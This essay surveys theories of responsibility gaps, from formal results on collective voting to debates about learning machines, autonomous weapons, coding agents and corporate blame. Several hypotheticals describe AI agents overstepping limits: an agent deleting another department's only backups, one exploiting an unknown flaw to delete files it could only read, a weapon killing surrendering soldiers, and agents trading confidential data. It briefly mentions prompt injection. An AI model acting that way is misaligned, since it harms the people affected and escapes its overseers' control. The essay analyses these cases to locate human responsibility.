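*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that only an "elected dictatorship" can guarantee that a decision never leaves a responsibility void. In such a procedure, however the decision unfolds, there is a point at which one person can force either answer, though it need not be the same person each time. In one example, a dean can decide a question herself or pass it to a committee of three that votes in secret. No committee member can guarantee either result, so none of them is ever responsible, but the dean always is because she could have decided the question herself. By this definition of responsibility, a chief executive who hands an unpopular release decision to a committee remains responsible for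 whatever it decides.

Suppose Ann is the first person in a decision who can force an answer, and she can force a yes but not a no. Nobody else can force a no at that point, because Ann could stop them. She can keep pushing for a yes, and since she could not force a no at the start, the others can act so that she never becomes able to. The answer is then yes, and nobody could have guaranteed a no at any point, so there is a void. To avoid voids, the first person who can force an answer must therefore be able to force either one.

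The theorem applies only to yes-or-no decisions in which everyone knows what happened at earlier steps, and it requires someone to be responsible for every outcome, good or bad. It no longer holds when there is a third option. Suppose a safety board, acting as one, strikes out one of three options (full release, limited release or no release), and the chief executive chooses between the other two. The board could have struck out whichever option she chose, so it is always responsible, but neither the board nor the executive ever has the power to impose any of the three.

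Eliminating diffusion also has drawbacks. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that when people act in turn and see all earlier moves, any procedure without diffusion is an elected dictatorship. If only two people take part, one of them can decide the outcome from the start. Elected dictatorships can still have diffusion. When the US president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, each could have made it law, even though Congress had the power to decide either way all along. A secret majority vote avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no voter can guarantee any outcome, which leaves a responsibility void.

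Jiang and Naumov point out that if only harmful outcomes matter, companies have more freedom, because many nontrivial procedures then avoid both voids and diffusion. They also prove that no algorithm can quickly check every large procedure for either problem unless P equals NP, which is an open question in computer science. A committee of five can go through the cases by hand, but a company that lets hundreds of AI agents make decisions together may not be able to.

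### Responsibility for a void, and peer oversight

A person may be responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for a harm, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility. In their example, a conference paper goes unreviewed. If the chair assigned it to a reviewer, the reviewer is responsible. If the chair never assigned it, nobody is responsible for the missing review, but the chair is responsible for that void. The carmaker's case is similar, because whoever wrote the specifications could have made somebody responsible for testing the two programs together but didn't.

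Suppose three factories with 20 kilograms each decide in the order A, B, C. If A holds back and B dumps, the fish can no longer be saved, and no single factory could have guaranteed their survival. But by holding back, B could have made sure that C would be responsible for any deaths, so B has second-order responsibility. If A dumps, nobody has even second-order responsibility, but A could have prevented that by holding back, so A has third-order responsibility. Jiang and Naumov prove that when *n* people each act once, in turn, someone is always responsible at some order up to *n*, provided they could have avoided the harm together.

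This result is reassuring, but the person it implies is responsible may have had no idea what was at stake. It is most useful as a reason to ask who set up the procedure. Thompson reaches a similar conclusion without the mathematics. He recommends "design responsibility", which means naming particular people to monitor an organization's structure and to change it, or recommend changes, when it is faulty, so that everyone will know whom to blame if they fail. He wants these overseers to be independent and well informed, but admits that the two requirements conflict, because people learn most about an organization from friends inside it.

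In *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) treat diffusion of responsibility as a goal. A procedure has peer *k*-oversight if at least *k* agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. In their example, six factories surround three lakes. Each factory must discharge its waste into one of two lakes, four factories can reach each lake, and the fish in a lake die if all four discharge into it. One AI agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three. If one agent malfunctions, the other can still protect the fish by sending one discharge to each lake, because the malfunctioning agent can add at most two more to any lake.

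Mohsen and Naumov prove that if a company can achieve *k*-oversight by reassigning control over the steps of a decision, it can do so with exactly *k* agents. For example, a company that wants two agents to be able to stop every harm needs to divide control between only two, if any assignment would work. Given a full map of the possible decisions, an efficient algorithm can find such an assignment or show that none exists.

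In his earlier papers, Naumov treats diffusion of responsibility as generally undesirable, because each responsible party can blame the other or wait for the other to act. Both views have merit, because a second person who can stop a harm is valuable before it happens, but having two responsible people makes it easier for each to blame the other afterward. The mathematics cannot determine whether two overseers will watch more carefully than one or each relax because the other is there.

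### A release decision

Suppose five senior people at an AI company unanimously approve a new model, and it later causes serious harm. Their responsibility depends on the voting rule they used.

| Rule for release | Who could have prevented it alone | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Any one approval is enough | Nobody | 1/5 each |
| A majority must approve, by secret vote | Nobody | 1/3 each |
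| All five must approve | All five | 1 each |
| The chief executive decides and the others advise | The chief executive | 1 for her, 0 for the others |

The last row applies only if the advice had no effect. If the chief executive would have followed a warning, the advisers' silence was also a cause.

A majority vote is a poor way to approve something dangerous, since five people can approve a model that none of them could have stopped alone. Requiring all five to approve solves this problem, but then nobody can guarantee a model's release. If one of them blocks a medical model that would have saved many lives, there is a responsibility void for the failure to release it.

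Letting the chief executive decide avoids both problems, because she could have prevented either outcome, but then nobody else can stop a release that she wants. Naumov and Tao's theorem shows that this tradeoff is unavoidable for the yes-or-no procedures it covers. In a procedure without voids, the first person who can force an answer can force a release, which nobody else can then stop. A company therefore can't give two people a veto over every release and also ensure that someone is counterfactually responsible for every refusal. For a model that might help people make weapons, it should fear a bad release more than a bad refusal, and so give at least two people a veto. It can still require anyone who uses the veto to explain why in writing, because people can be accountable for a decision even if they couldn't have guaranteed the opposite result.

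A veto is useful only to someone who knows what they are approving. If the head of security sees only the security tests, she could veto a release that is dangerous in some other way, but she would have no reason to. At least one person with a veto should see all the test results.

In *Responsible Mechanism Design*, Naumov (2026) suggests hiding information as one way to control the diffusion of responsibility, since people aren't responsible for failing to prevent what they didn't know how to prevent. That may be harmless among self-driving cars at an intersection, but in a company it would excuse people by keeping them ignorant.

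Another of Naumov's proposals shows why removing diffusion of responsibility should not be a goal in itself. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a collision with a self-driving vehicle. In his simplified model of the accident, the autopilot and the human driver could each have prevented her death, so both are responsible. He shows that if only the driver could decide when to take control, the driver alone would be responsible for a crash that followed. But Jiang and Naumov think an artificial agent's responsibility should probably pass to its owner and manufacturer. If so, the redesign would relieve Uber of responsibility and leave all of it with the driver, without making pedestrians safer.

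### Power to prevent harm is not blame

Many of these papers base their definition on the principle that nobody is morally responsible for an act they could not have avoided, and they cite Harry Frankfurt for it. But Frankfurt stated the principle to argue against it, and Mohsen and Naumov acknowledge in a footnote that he constructed cases in which it fails. In one, Jones acts on his own while Black stands ready to force him. The release manager resembles Jones when she signs willingly but her director would have overruled any refusal. Under the formal definition, she is not responsible, because she could not have prevented the release.

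Chockler and Halpern's measure handles such cases better. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. The release manager is in much the same position as Suzy, and the director's readiness to act does not absolve her.

Voting raises a related difficulty. Mohsen and Naumov imagine three people who vote unanimously in secret to kill a cat. None could have saved it alone, and no single vote guaranteed its death, yet most people would hold all three responsible. "Best-effort" responsibility explains this judgment, because each failed to do the one thing that might have helped. The same is true of the five executives if they approved the model by majority vote. Each should have voted against a release they knew to be dangerous, even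 if they expected to lose.

Causing a harm also differs from being to blame for it, because blame depends on what a person knew when they acted. Chockler and Halpern imagine a firing squad of ten in which one rifle has live bullets, the rest have blanks, and nobody knows which is which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But each of the ten has a degree of *blame* of 1/10, which is the degree of responsibility he should have expected when he fired. Similarly, ten labs that each release a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster have taken the same risk, even if only one disaster happens.

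Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and the alternatives they had, so even this is not moral blame. They say that President Truman was certainly partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done and what would have followed.

The results also depend on when the model starts. Naumov's uncle once braked for a yellow light, and a truck hit his car from behind and broke his neck. In Jiang and Naumov's model, the truck could not have stopped in time, so only the uncle, who could have driven on, is responsible for the collision. It would be absurd to blame him for obeying the law. If the model had started a minute earlier, when the truck driver was choosing how closely to follow, the driver might have been responsible as well. People investigating an AI accident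 can make the same mistake if they start with the engineer who approved the release and leave out the managers who set the deadline months before.

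## Whether learning systems leave no one responsible

The carmaker could have prevented its accident by putting together what its two teams already knew. But a machine that learns from experience may do harm in a way nobody on any team knew about. Some philosophers conclude that no human is responsible for such harm. They call this a responsibility gap, a term Matthias (2004) introduced for such machines in *The responsibility gap*.

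Matthias starts with how people divide responsibility for ordinary products. If someone uses a candle properly and burns her house down, she is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Each answers for what they could control. With a learning machine this division breaks down, because its behaviour keeps changing after the sale and no manual can tell the buyer what to expect. His argument runs roughly as follows:

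1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
3. The machine is not responsible either.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible.

Matthias says little about the third premise, but most writers on the subject assume, as *Instrumental Robots* does, that current AI systems are not moral agents.

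One of Matthias's examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the elevator will perform well in the long run, but making errors is part of how it learns. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Matthias does not think society can give up learning machines, because simpler programs cannot diagnose diseases or explore planets. He wants morality and the law to find a way to deal with the responsibility gap.

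### A weapon that chooses its targets

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system has not malfunctioned. It might have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Prosecutors would charge a human pilot with a war crime for this, so Sparrow asks whom they should charge instead.

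The programmers may not be responsible if they warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong people. Even if they didn't, Sparrow thinks that the more a weapon can learn and decide for itself, the less its programmers are responsible for its decisions, just as parents are not responsible for what their grown children do. The commanding officer is a better candidate, because an officer who orders an artillery strike accepts the risk that a shell will land in the wrong place and is responsible if it does. Sparrow accepts this comparison for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, but not for one that really chooses its own targets. The machine itself could be punished only if it could suffer in a way that moves us. But then we would have to mourn its death like a soldier's, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

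Matthias wants to accept the responsibility gap, whereas Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can answer for each death, because otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin. An army could decide to hold the commander responsible anyway, but he thinks this would be unfair.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on what it means for a weapon to choose. He admits that the sense in which it "could" attack other targets remains somewhat mysterious. If choosing only means that the weapon learns and sometimes surprises people, the comparison with artillery holds and the commander is responsible. Nobody has built a weapon that chooses in the stronger sense, deciding as a grown child does. Sparrow places future weapons between these two cases and compares them to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but are too young to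 be fully responsible for them.

Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers does not help him much. An officer who arms a ten-year-old bears much of the responsibility if the child shoots civilians, because he knew he could not control the child. But recruiting children is wrong whatever they go on to do, so we can't infer from this example how to judge an officer who uses a carefully tested weapon. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem because it already distributes responsibility among people of different ranks.

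### Choosing to release it

An elevator company can decide whether to sell an elevator that learns by making mistakes, even if it can't control which passenger will wait too long. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the company might be responsible for selling such an elevator without a proper warning, though he calls this "a different point". His critics think it is the main point, and they deny that people must control a machine at the moment of the harm to be responsible for what it does.

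Lauwaert and Oimann defend this reply in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook. They imagine a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure, but she knew she might have one and drove anyway, so she is responsible. In the same way, they argue, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knows it may kill civilians, even if he can't say when or where.

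The example is convincing partly because driving with a high risk of seizures is reckless. Every driver knows that she might have a stroke, but nobody blames a healthy driver who has one. Blame requires wrongdoing as well as knowledge of the risk, so it matters whether the risk was reasonable. If the elevator company tested its product well, warned its customers and shortened the average wait, it did nothing wrong, and nobody is to blame for the missed meeting.

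Matthias is therefore right that sometimes nobody is responsible, but this isn't unique to learning machines. He himself says that nobody is responsible when a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, and that society bears the cost. Learning machines may make such accidents more common, but there were accidents for which nobody was responsible long before these machines existed.

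Matthias also dismisses statistics too quickly. He says it doesn't help to know that 97 percent of elevators work almost perfectly, because that is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but anyone judging the decision to sell the elevators would need that figure. A company that sells elevators knowing that they strand one passenger in a thousand has accepted that rate, even though it can't predict which passengers will be stranded.

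Makers can often limit what a machine does without predicting it. The maker of the robot dog could have capped its speed without knowing that it would learn to gallop. The elevator company could have added a rule that any call more than five minutes old takes priority over whatever the elevator has learned. Both machines would still have surprised their makers, but they would have done much less harm.

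### Machines under human direction

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, denies that self-driving cars and military robots act independently. If an adult and a child rob a bank, and the child holds the gun and does most of the work, the adult is still responsible for having planned the robbery and being ready to step in if something went wrong. Nyholm thinks the machines are in a similar position to the child, because people choose their goals, supervise them and can stop or modify them. He describes this as a collaboration in which the humans are in charge.

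Nyholm suggests finding the responsible humans by asking who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who can best observe it and who understands how it works. These may be different people. A car's owner chooses the destination and can turn the car off, while the manufacturer understands the software and updates it. Nyholm does not try to settle how much responsibility each of them has, but he claims that this is a different problem from having nobody to hold responsible.

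He accepts that there could be real gaps if people lost control of a machine and could not stop it. His reply therefore holds only to the extent that people effectively supervise the machine. A company that sells a car as self-driving does not give the passenger much control by naming her its supervisor.

In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) also question Matthias's starting point. They call the conditions of control and knowledge a red herring, because evidence from cognitive science shows that people have similar trouble understanding and controlling their own behaviour. If imperfect control removed responsibility, it would excuse much of what people do without machines.

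### Answering without being at fault

Lauwaert and Oimann admit that there may be a responsibility gap when a machine does harm of a kind that nobody could have foreseen, but they argue that this would not necessarily be a problem. Engineers can repair the system to prevent the harm from happening again, without punishing anyone, and a funeral can affirm the value of a dead soldier's life. This partly answers Sparrow, who thinks a victim's relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were, which they cannot learn from a funeral.

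Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that people can owe an answer for a harm that was not their fault. He starts with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's family an answer, even if it is only that he did his best and failed. It would be callous to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. On Kiener's account, a person must answer for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. Michael Davis reached a similar conclusion about a careful driver who hits a cat.

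Kiener denies that every kind of responsibility requires control and foresight. He imagines that Carol designs a car's software to speed up when the road is clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. In Kiener's view, Carol and Dan both have to answer for it, and so do the testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility.

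He thinks this causes a dilemma, because it is impractical to hold so many people responsible but arbitrary to pick out a few. But he also allows that people who contributed more may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first, which suggests a less arbitrary way to choose.

Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap can reply that the gap was always about blame, and that Kiener has changed the subject. Kiener answers that if victims could count on getting explanations from everyone involved, it is unclear why they would also need someone to blame. That seems right for the crash in the fog, but less convincing for the soldiers who were trying to surrender. Their families might hear careful explanations from a dozen people and still object that none of those people decided whether the soldiers should live.

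Kiener and David Enoch have argued that someone in a suitable position can also take on responsibility voluntarily, by declaring that she is responsible. They accept that there may be a gap when the harm happens, but deny that it has to stay open. Critics object that nobody can create responsibility out of nothing. Kiener replies that the people involved already had to answer for the harm, and that by volunteering they let others hold them responsible without singling them out unfairly. But this solution helps victims only if someone chooses to take responsibility, as statements from two companies suggest. After a Google self-driving car hit a bus in February 2016, Google said, as Nyholm reports, "We clearly bear some responsibility". After the fatal Autopilot crash that May, Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

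### Does the gap reduce to older problems?

Joan Llorca Albareda thinks the debate has misunderstood what kind of problem the responsibility gap is. Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the Gap* (2024), and in a journal article of the same name (2025), that it reduces to either the problem of many hands or the problem of collective agency, which is whether a group can be a responsible agent.

Llorca Albareda argues that the responsibility gap depends on a failure of control, so it matters what kind of agent an AI system is. The system might be a moral agent that can bear responsibility, a moral agent that cannot, or not a moral agent. If it cannot bear responsibility, only humans can, and the problem is the familiar one of dividing responsibility among many contributors. If it can, Llorca Albareda thinks we must stop looking for a responsible individual and understand the system through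 the idea of a responsible collective.

On this view, AI makes people responsible for new things, namely the huge datasets and the criteria that developers use in training, and it has more impact than other technologies because so many AI systems are used in so many places. But the responsibility gap itself isn't new. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) supports this part of the argument by showing that philosophers also debate such gaps for governments, companies and other groups.

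Work on AI governance often attributes responsibility gaps to the problem of many hands. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* traces them to fragmented institutions and the number of humans involved, rather than to any agency in the machine. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* suggests that if a model is biased because the English language is, responsibility might extend to the whole community of English speakers, past and present. A useful account of many hands has to limit responsibility to a much smaller group, because someone who loses a job because of a biased model cannot ask that whole community for an explanation.

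Lauwaert and Oimann would reject reducing responsibility gaps to the problem of many hands. They illustrate that problem with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized in 1987 with its doors open, killing nearly 200 people. Nobody had checked the doors, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. Several people were responsible, but it was hard to work out who was responsible for what. In a responsibility gap, by contrast, nobody is responsible. Their account of many hands fits the ferry, but many hands can also leave nobody to blame. At the carmaker, both team leads and the release manager could each have had a valid excuse, even if their software did not learn.

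A machine with only one maker is a harder case for Llorca Albareda. *Delegated agency* discusses the golem of Jewish legend, a clay servant made by Rabbi Loew alone. Suppose the golem learned from experience and hurt someone in a way that the rabbi had no reason to expect. The same question of whether anyone was responsible would arise, even though only one person made the golem. Llorca Albareda could correctly reply that real AI systems always have many makers, but that is not what makes this harm unforeseeable, since a large group of makers might not have expected it either.

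The example suggests that we can tell the two problems apart by imagining that one person had known everything the contributors knew between them.

| Case | Could that person have foreseen the harm? | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker's software ignores a man carrying a mattress | Yes, by combining what the two teams knew | A problem of many hands |
| The elevator strands an executive | She could foresee that it would strand someone, but not whom | The company, for accepting that risk |
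| The robot dog gallops into a child | She could foresee that it might speed up | The maker, for not limiting its speed |
| The golem does harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect | No | Nobody is to blame |

Only the golem case is a responsibility gap of the kind Matthias described, and it looks much like an ordinary accident. Llorca Albareda is therefore right that many apparent gaps are problems of many hands, but wrong that all of them are.

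The reduction is weaker for collective responsibility. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* describes a proposal by the philosopher Christian List that AI systems might bear responsibility just as organisations do. But an organisation acts through people who can apologise and change its rules, and an AI system has no such members. If it could bear responsibility without them, it would be a responsible individual, and there would be no need to appeal to a collective. Isaac Taylor examined several models of collective responsibility and found them of limited use in filling the gap, because some do not apply to AI and others identify a kind of responsibility that does not remove the problems of having nobody responsible.

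### When AI writes the code

Matthias anticipated machine-written software in 2004, when he discussed genetic programming, in which simulated evolution produces a program. He thought it took away the last of the designer's control. Machine-written software is now routine. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) cites an April 2026 statement by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI generated 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 50 percent the previous fall, though engineers still approved it.

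A developer's approval of code matters more to responsibility than who wrote it. In *It Is Not My Code Anymore*, Camargo (2026) imagines a language model that accidentally writes an instruction to divide one by zero. A developer approves the change without reading it closely, and the program fails, which stops a student from enrolling. Camargo points out that the model wrote the faulty line, but that responsibility is a separate question. There is no responsibility gap in this case, since a developer who had paid attention would probably have caught the error.

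Some developers explicitly take on this responsibility. *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026) quotes Armin Ronacher, who judges every line as if he had written it himself. Another developer says, "These days I don't read much code anymore." He can't excuse himself by saying he didn't know what was in the code, because he chose not to look.

Some reviewers don't have time to read all the code they approve. Suppose a team's coding agents change 20,000 lines a day and a careful engineer can check 300 lines an hour. Checking everything would take about 67 hours a day, or more than eight engineers working full time. If the company employs only two, they will approve most of the code unread, and whoever decided that two were enough is mainly to blame.

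Machine-written code also makes explanations harder to get. *Agentic process evidence* points out that code review relies on colleagues being able to question the author later, which they can't do once a coding agent's session has ended. The engineer who approved the change may be the only person left to explain it, and she may never have understood it.

In *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), Treude analysed 14 policy documents for nine coding tools. According to *Where Accountability Lives* (2026), he found that the providers generally make users responsible for the correctness of the output, however much of the work the tool did by itself. Such terms can't give an engineer knowledge or control that she lacks. *Where Accountability Lives* adds that a record of her approval may not show whether she checked anything.

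### When agents work for days

Matthias also worried about software agents that act where their maker cannot observe them, so that the maker might learn of a fault only much later. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) applies Matthias's argument to current AI agents. An agent might commit a crime for which nobody is responsible, because the developer and the user cannot predict what it will do and the law cannot hold the agent itself responsible.

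This argument moves too quickly from unpredictability to a responsibility gap. Krook lists several reasons why an agent might depart from its instructions, including errors, goals that differ from the user's, and "prompt injection", in which a third party plants instructions for the agent to follow. In that last case, whoever planted the instructions is plainly to blame.

Suppose a manager tells an AI agent on Friday to cut her company's cloud-computing bill and gives it permission to delete files. By Monday, it has deleted another department's only backups. She could not have predicted which files it would delete, but she knew it could delete some, and she could have made it ask first. She is responsible for unnecessarily letting it delete files without approval.

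If she had only let the agent read files, and it deleted them by exploiting an unknown flaw in the system, she would have a much better excuse. If the developer had seen the model exploit such flaws in tests, the developer could have foreseen this kind of harm and should have warned customers or fixed the model. If the tests were thorough and nothing like this had ever happened, the case begins to resemble that of the golem.

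The longer an agent works alone, the less Nyholm's picture of supervision fits, and the more important the limits that people set before it starts become. Lauwaert and Oimann say that cars and weapons can cause only a limited range of accidents, but this is harder to say of an agent that can write software, send emails and spend money. Yet not knowing what an agent might do is a reason to give it fewer permissions, and someone who ignores that reason cannot later use her ignorance as an excuse.

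Agents can also trigger one another's actions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that responsibility then becomes diffuse across owners, users and designers. If one company's purchasing agent asks another company's sales agent for a discount, and the sales agent offers it in exchange for confidential data, each owner may say that the other's agent started it. A log of the agents' messages could settle the dispute. If neither company kept one, both would at least be to blame for that, because keeping a log was entirely within their control.

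## Whether a company can be to blame beyond its staff

When we blame two companies for not keeping a log, we may only mean that some of their managers should have kept one. Individualists about responsibility think this is all we can mean, because only people can be to blame. Collectivists think a company can be to blame as well, sometimes when none of its staff are. Both sides accept that employees often deserve blame, but they disagree about whether a company can deserve any beyond what its employees deserve.

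### Reasons of the company's own

Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can have reasons that none of its directors share. He started from the company's internal decision structure, meaning its chart of who answers to whom and its rules for turning certain people's votes into a company decision. For example, three directors might approve a driverless delivery van because one wants a bonus, another wants to please the chair and the third wants the meeting to end. If they followed the rules, and the approval fits the company's policy of expanding into deliveries, then on French's view the company approved the van in order to expand. He thought this was enough to make companies "full-fledged moral persons", with the rights and duties that moral persons normally have.

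In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defends a more modest view, building on his work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. For List, an agent is anything that has something like beliefs and goals and acts on them. Even a thermostat qualifies, since it registers the temperature, has a target and turns on the heating. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents that maximize profits. List thinks that if we have to treat something as an agent to best explain what it does, we have a provisional reason to believe it is one, much as physicists have reason to believe in the forces their explanations require.

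Agency alone is not enough for blame, since nobody blames a thermostat. Besides the usual knowledge and control, List requires that the agent be able to judge whether its choices are right or wrong and to act on that judgement. A carmaker seems to meet these requirements if it has a safety board, reads its own test data and considers a less risky design before rejecting it. A crowd of pedestrians in a stampede does not meet them, so if no pedestrian was careless and neither the police nor the local government did anything wrong, nobody is to blame for the injuries.

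The stampede also shows why, as List himself says, collectivists can't argue that companies must be responsible just because it would be unfortunate if nobody were. He and Pettit need another reason to think that a company's judgements are more than a summary of those of its members, and they find one in a puzzle about voting.

### A launch vote

Three engineers have to decide whether their company should launch a driver-assistance feature. They all accept the company's policy, which is to ship if the sensing and the software are both adequate, and not otherwise.

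| | Is the sensing adequate? | Is the software adequate? | Ship? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Chloe | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

This is an example of the discursive dilemma. Most of the engineers think the sensing is adequate and most think the software is adequate, but only Ana would ship. If the company counts the votes on each part, it ships. If it counts the votes on the launch, it holds the feature back, even though it is committed to saying that both parts are adequate and that adequate parts are enough to ship. It could not then give a regulator a coherent reason for its decision.

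The company's view can differ even more from its members' views. In List's example, three judges answer three questions, and each judge says no to a different one. Each question gets a two-to-one majority for yes, so if the court votes question by question, it finds the defendant liable even though all three judges think he isn't. With a third question, about the warnings to the driver, the carmaker could ship a feature that all three engineers wanted to hold back. Changing the voting rule would not remove the problem. List cites a general result that a democratic group can't always follow its majority on each of several connected questions and remain consistent.

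Voting on the parts is also defensible. Suppose each engineer independently misjudges each part one time in ten. When both parts are adequate, a company that votes on the parts ships 94 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent if it votes on the launch. When exactly one part is inadequate, it wrongly ships 2.7 percent of the time if it votes on the parts and 2.3 percent if it votes on the launch. A company that feared accidents much more than delays would therefore vote on the launch.

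Suppose the company ships, and a car hits someone. Ben turns out to have been right about the software, and he voted accordingly. Ana and Chloe misjudged it, but on reasonable evidence. There is little to blame any of the three for, and Pettit concludes that this can leave a deficit, where individuals deserve less blame than the harm seems to call for. But the company had Ben's answer in its records and could have refused to ship.

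Pettit's real-life example is the *Herald of Free Enterprise* ferry disaster. An inquiry found the operator "infected with the disease of sloppiness", as one commentator put it, but no individual was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed to match the loss of life.

Moen (2023), in *Against Corporate Responsibility*, replies to this argument that members can use their votes to change the group's decision. If Ben knew that the company would count votes on the parts, he could have voted against the sensing as well. The sensing would then have failed by two votes to one, and the company would not have shipped. Chloe could have done the same with the software. Moen concludes that members control the views their group arrives at and are responsible for what it does.

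Moen is right about the control, but Ben could have used it to stop the launch only by reporting that good sensors were bad. If reviewers did that routinely, the company's safety records would be worthless. Ben could instead have honestly told the others that the vote was heading for a launch that he and Chloe both opposed. If he saw this and kept quiet, he deserves some blame. If he spoke up and the company shipped anyway, his power to cast a false vote is a poor reason to blame him.

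### The individualist reply

The best-known opponent of corporate responsibility is the business ethicist Manuel Velasquez. In an early article, *Why corporations are not morally responsible for anything they do*, he argued roughly that someone is responsible for an act only if she forms the intention and carries it out with her own body. A company has no body, and every signature and keystroke at the carmaker is made by an employee.

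In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility* (2003), Velasquez argues that a core argument for treating a company as a separate moral agent depends on a mistake derived from the fallacy of division, the assumption that whatever is true of a whole is true of its parts. Ten people can surround a car, although none of them surrounds it alone, without there being an eleventh thing that surrounds it. Likewise, "the company shipped the feature" can be true and "Ben shipped the feature" false without there being an extra agent. Velasquez accepts that we attribute intentions to companies, but he thinks they are only "as if" intentions.

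List answers this kind of objection by comparing a company to a person. A person's muscles and visual cortex help her to act, but only she is the agent. Employees, unlike muscles, can refuse, but List replies that even if some part of her brain were itself an agent, her actions would still be hers. That is a fair defence of the claim that the company can also be an agent, but it doesn't excuse employees, because an engineer who can refuse remains responsible for not refusing.

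Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, argues that there is usually no responsibility deficit, because people have to take more care when they act in a group. Her argument does not depend on denying that companies are agents. One reason for this extra care resembles Parfit's point about small chances. A driver buying one part can ignore a one-in-a-million fault, but a carmaker buying a million parts can't. Knowledge and position also add to a person's duties. A dermatologist who notices a deadly lesion on another subway passenger may have a duty to warn him, even if a passenger without medical training would not.

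Her main example is a carmaker that wants to use a cheaper ignition switch. One of three engineers insists the switch is unsafe, another thinks it is safe but has doubts, and the senior engineer is sure it is safe. Under company policy, they vote, and the senior engineer writes a single report for all three. Policy also requires the board to defer to the design executive, who relies on the report, and the board approves the switch by nine votes to one. The board later triples production without hearing about the doubts spreading among employees, and six drivers die.

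Miller finds several people to blame, even though this looks like a deficit because nobody decided to build that many dangerous cars. The senior engineer should have reconsidered when his colleagues had doubts, and engineers who had doubts should have raised them outside the formal channels. Above all, somebody designed an approval process with only three reviewers, no room for dissent in the report and no way to appeal, and others knowingly kept it. Miller says such people have "caretaker" obligations. A company can't take moral care by itself, so those with enough knowledge and authority have to design and maintain rules that make it behave well, much as parents have to keep a young child from hurting others.

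On her account, we would ask who decided that votes on the parts would settle the launch, with no step at which Ben and Chloe could say they wouldn't ship. If that person was careless, there is someone to blame and no deficit. If the rule and the engineers' judgements were reasonable, it is hard to see what the company did wrong either, since it weighed the evidence sensibly and was unlucky. The launch vote therefore supports List and Pettit's claim that a company can hold a view most of its members reject, but it doesn't show that the company can be to blame when nobody else is.

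Pettit's conclusion is more plausible for faults that build up over years. Suppose that in 2015 a manager cuts the number of safety reviewers from five to three because the company only makes parking sensors. In 2019 another manager merges the reviewers' reports into one to save the board's time, and in 2023 a third has the board defer to that report. Each change is sensible at the time. By 2026 the company is using a process suited to parking sensors to approve software that steers cars, all three managers have left, and their successors started last month. Miller would say that somebody in charge should have noticed by now, and in most companies somebody should have. But if no manager was there long enough to notice, it is fairer to say that the company should have known than that any of them should have, because the company had all the records from those eleven years.

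### A company that cannot feel guilt

List thinks a company can be to blame even though it almost certainly has no experiences. Companies lack the dense internal feedback that seems to produce consciousness in brains, but they don't need feelings to make judgements, have information and control their choices. He thinks their lack of experiences affects their rights instead. A person has some rights because she matters in herself, but a company has rights, such as the right to own property, only where this serves people. Here List rejects part of what French claimed in 1979. On List's view, a regulator who closed a dangerous carmaker might wrong its workers but could not wrong the carmaker.

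Sparrow argues that machines can't be responsible because they can't suffer punishment. A company can't suffer either, although its staff and shareholders can, so anyone who accepts his argument but still blames companies has to explain the difference. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have suggested that some companies can have states that work like guilt without feeling like anything. For example, a carmaker might recognize that it did wrong, and apologize and change its testing for that reason. Settling a claim only because a trial would cost more would not show such a state.

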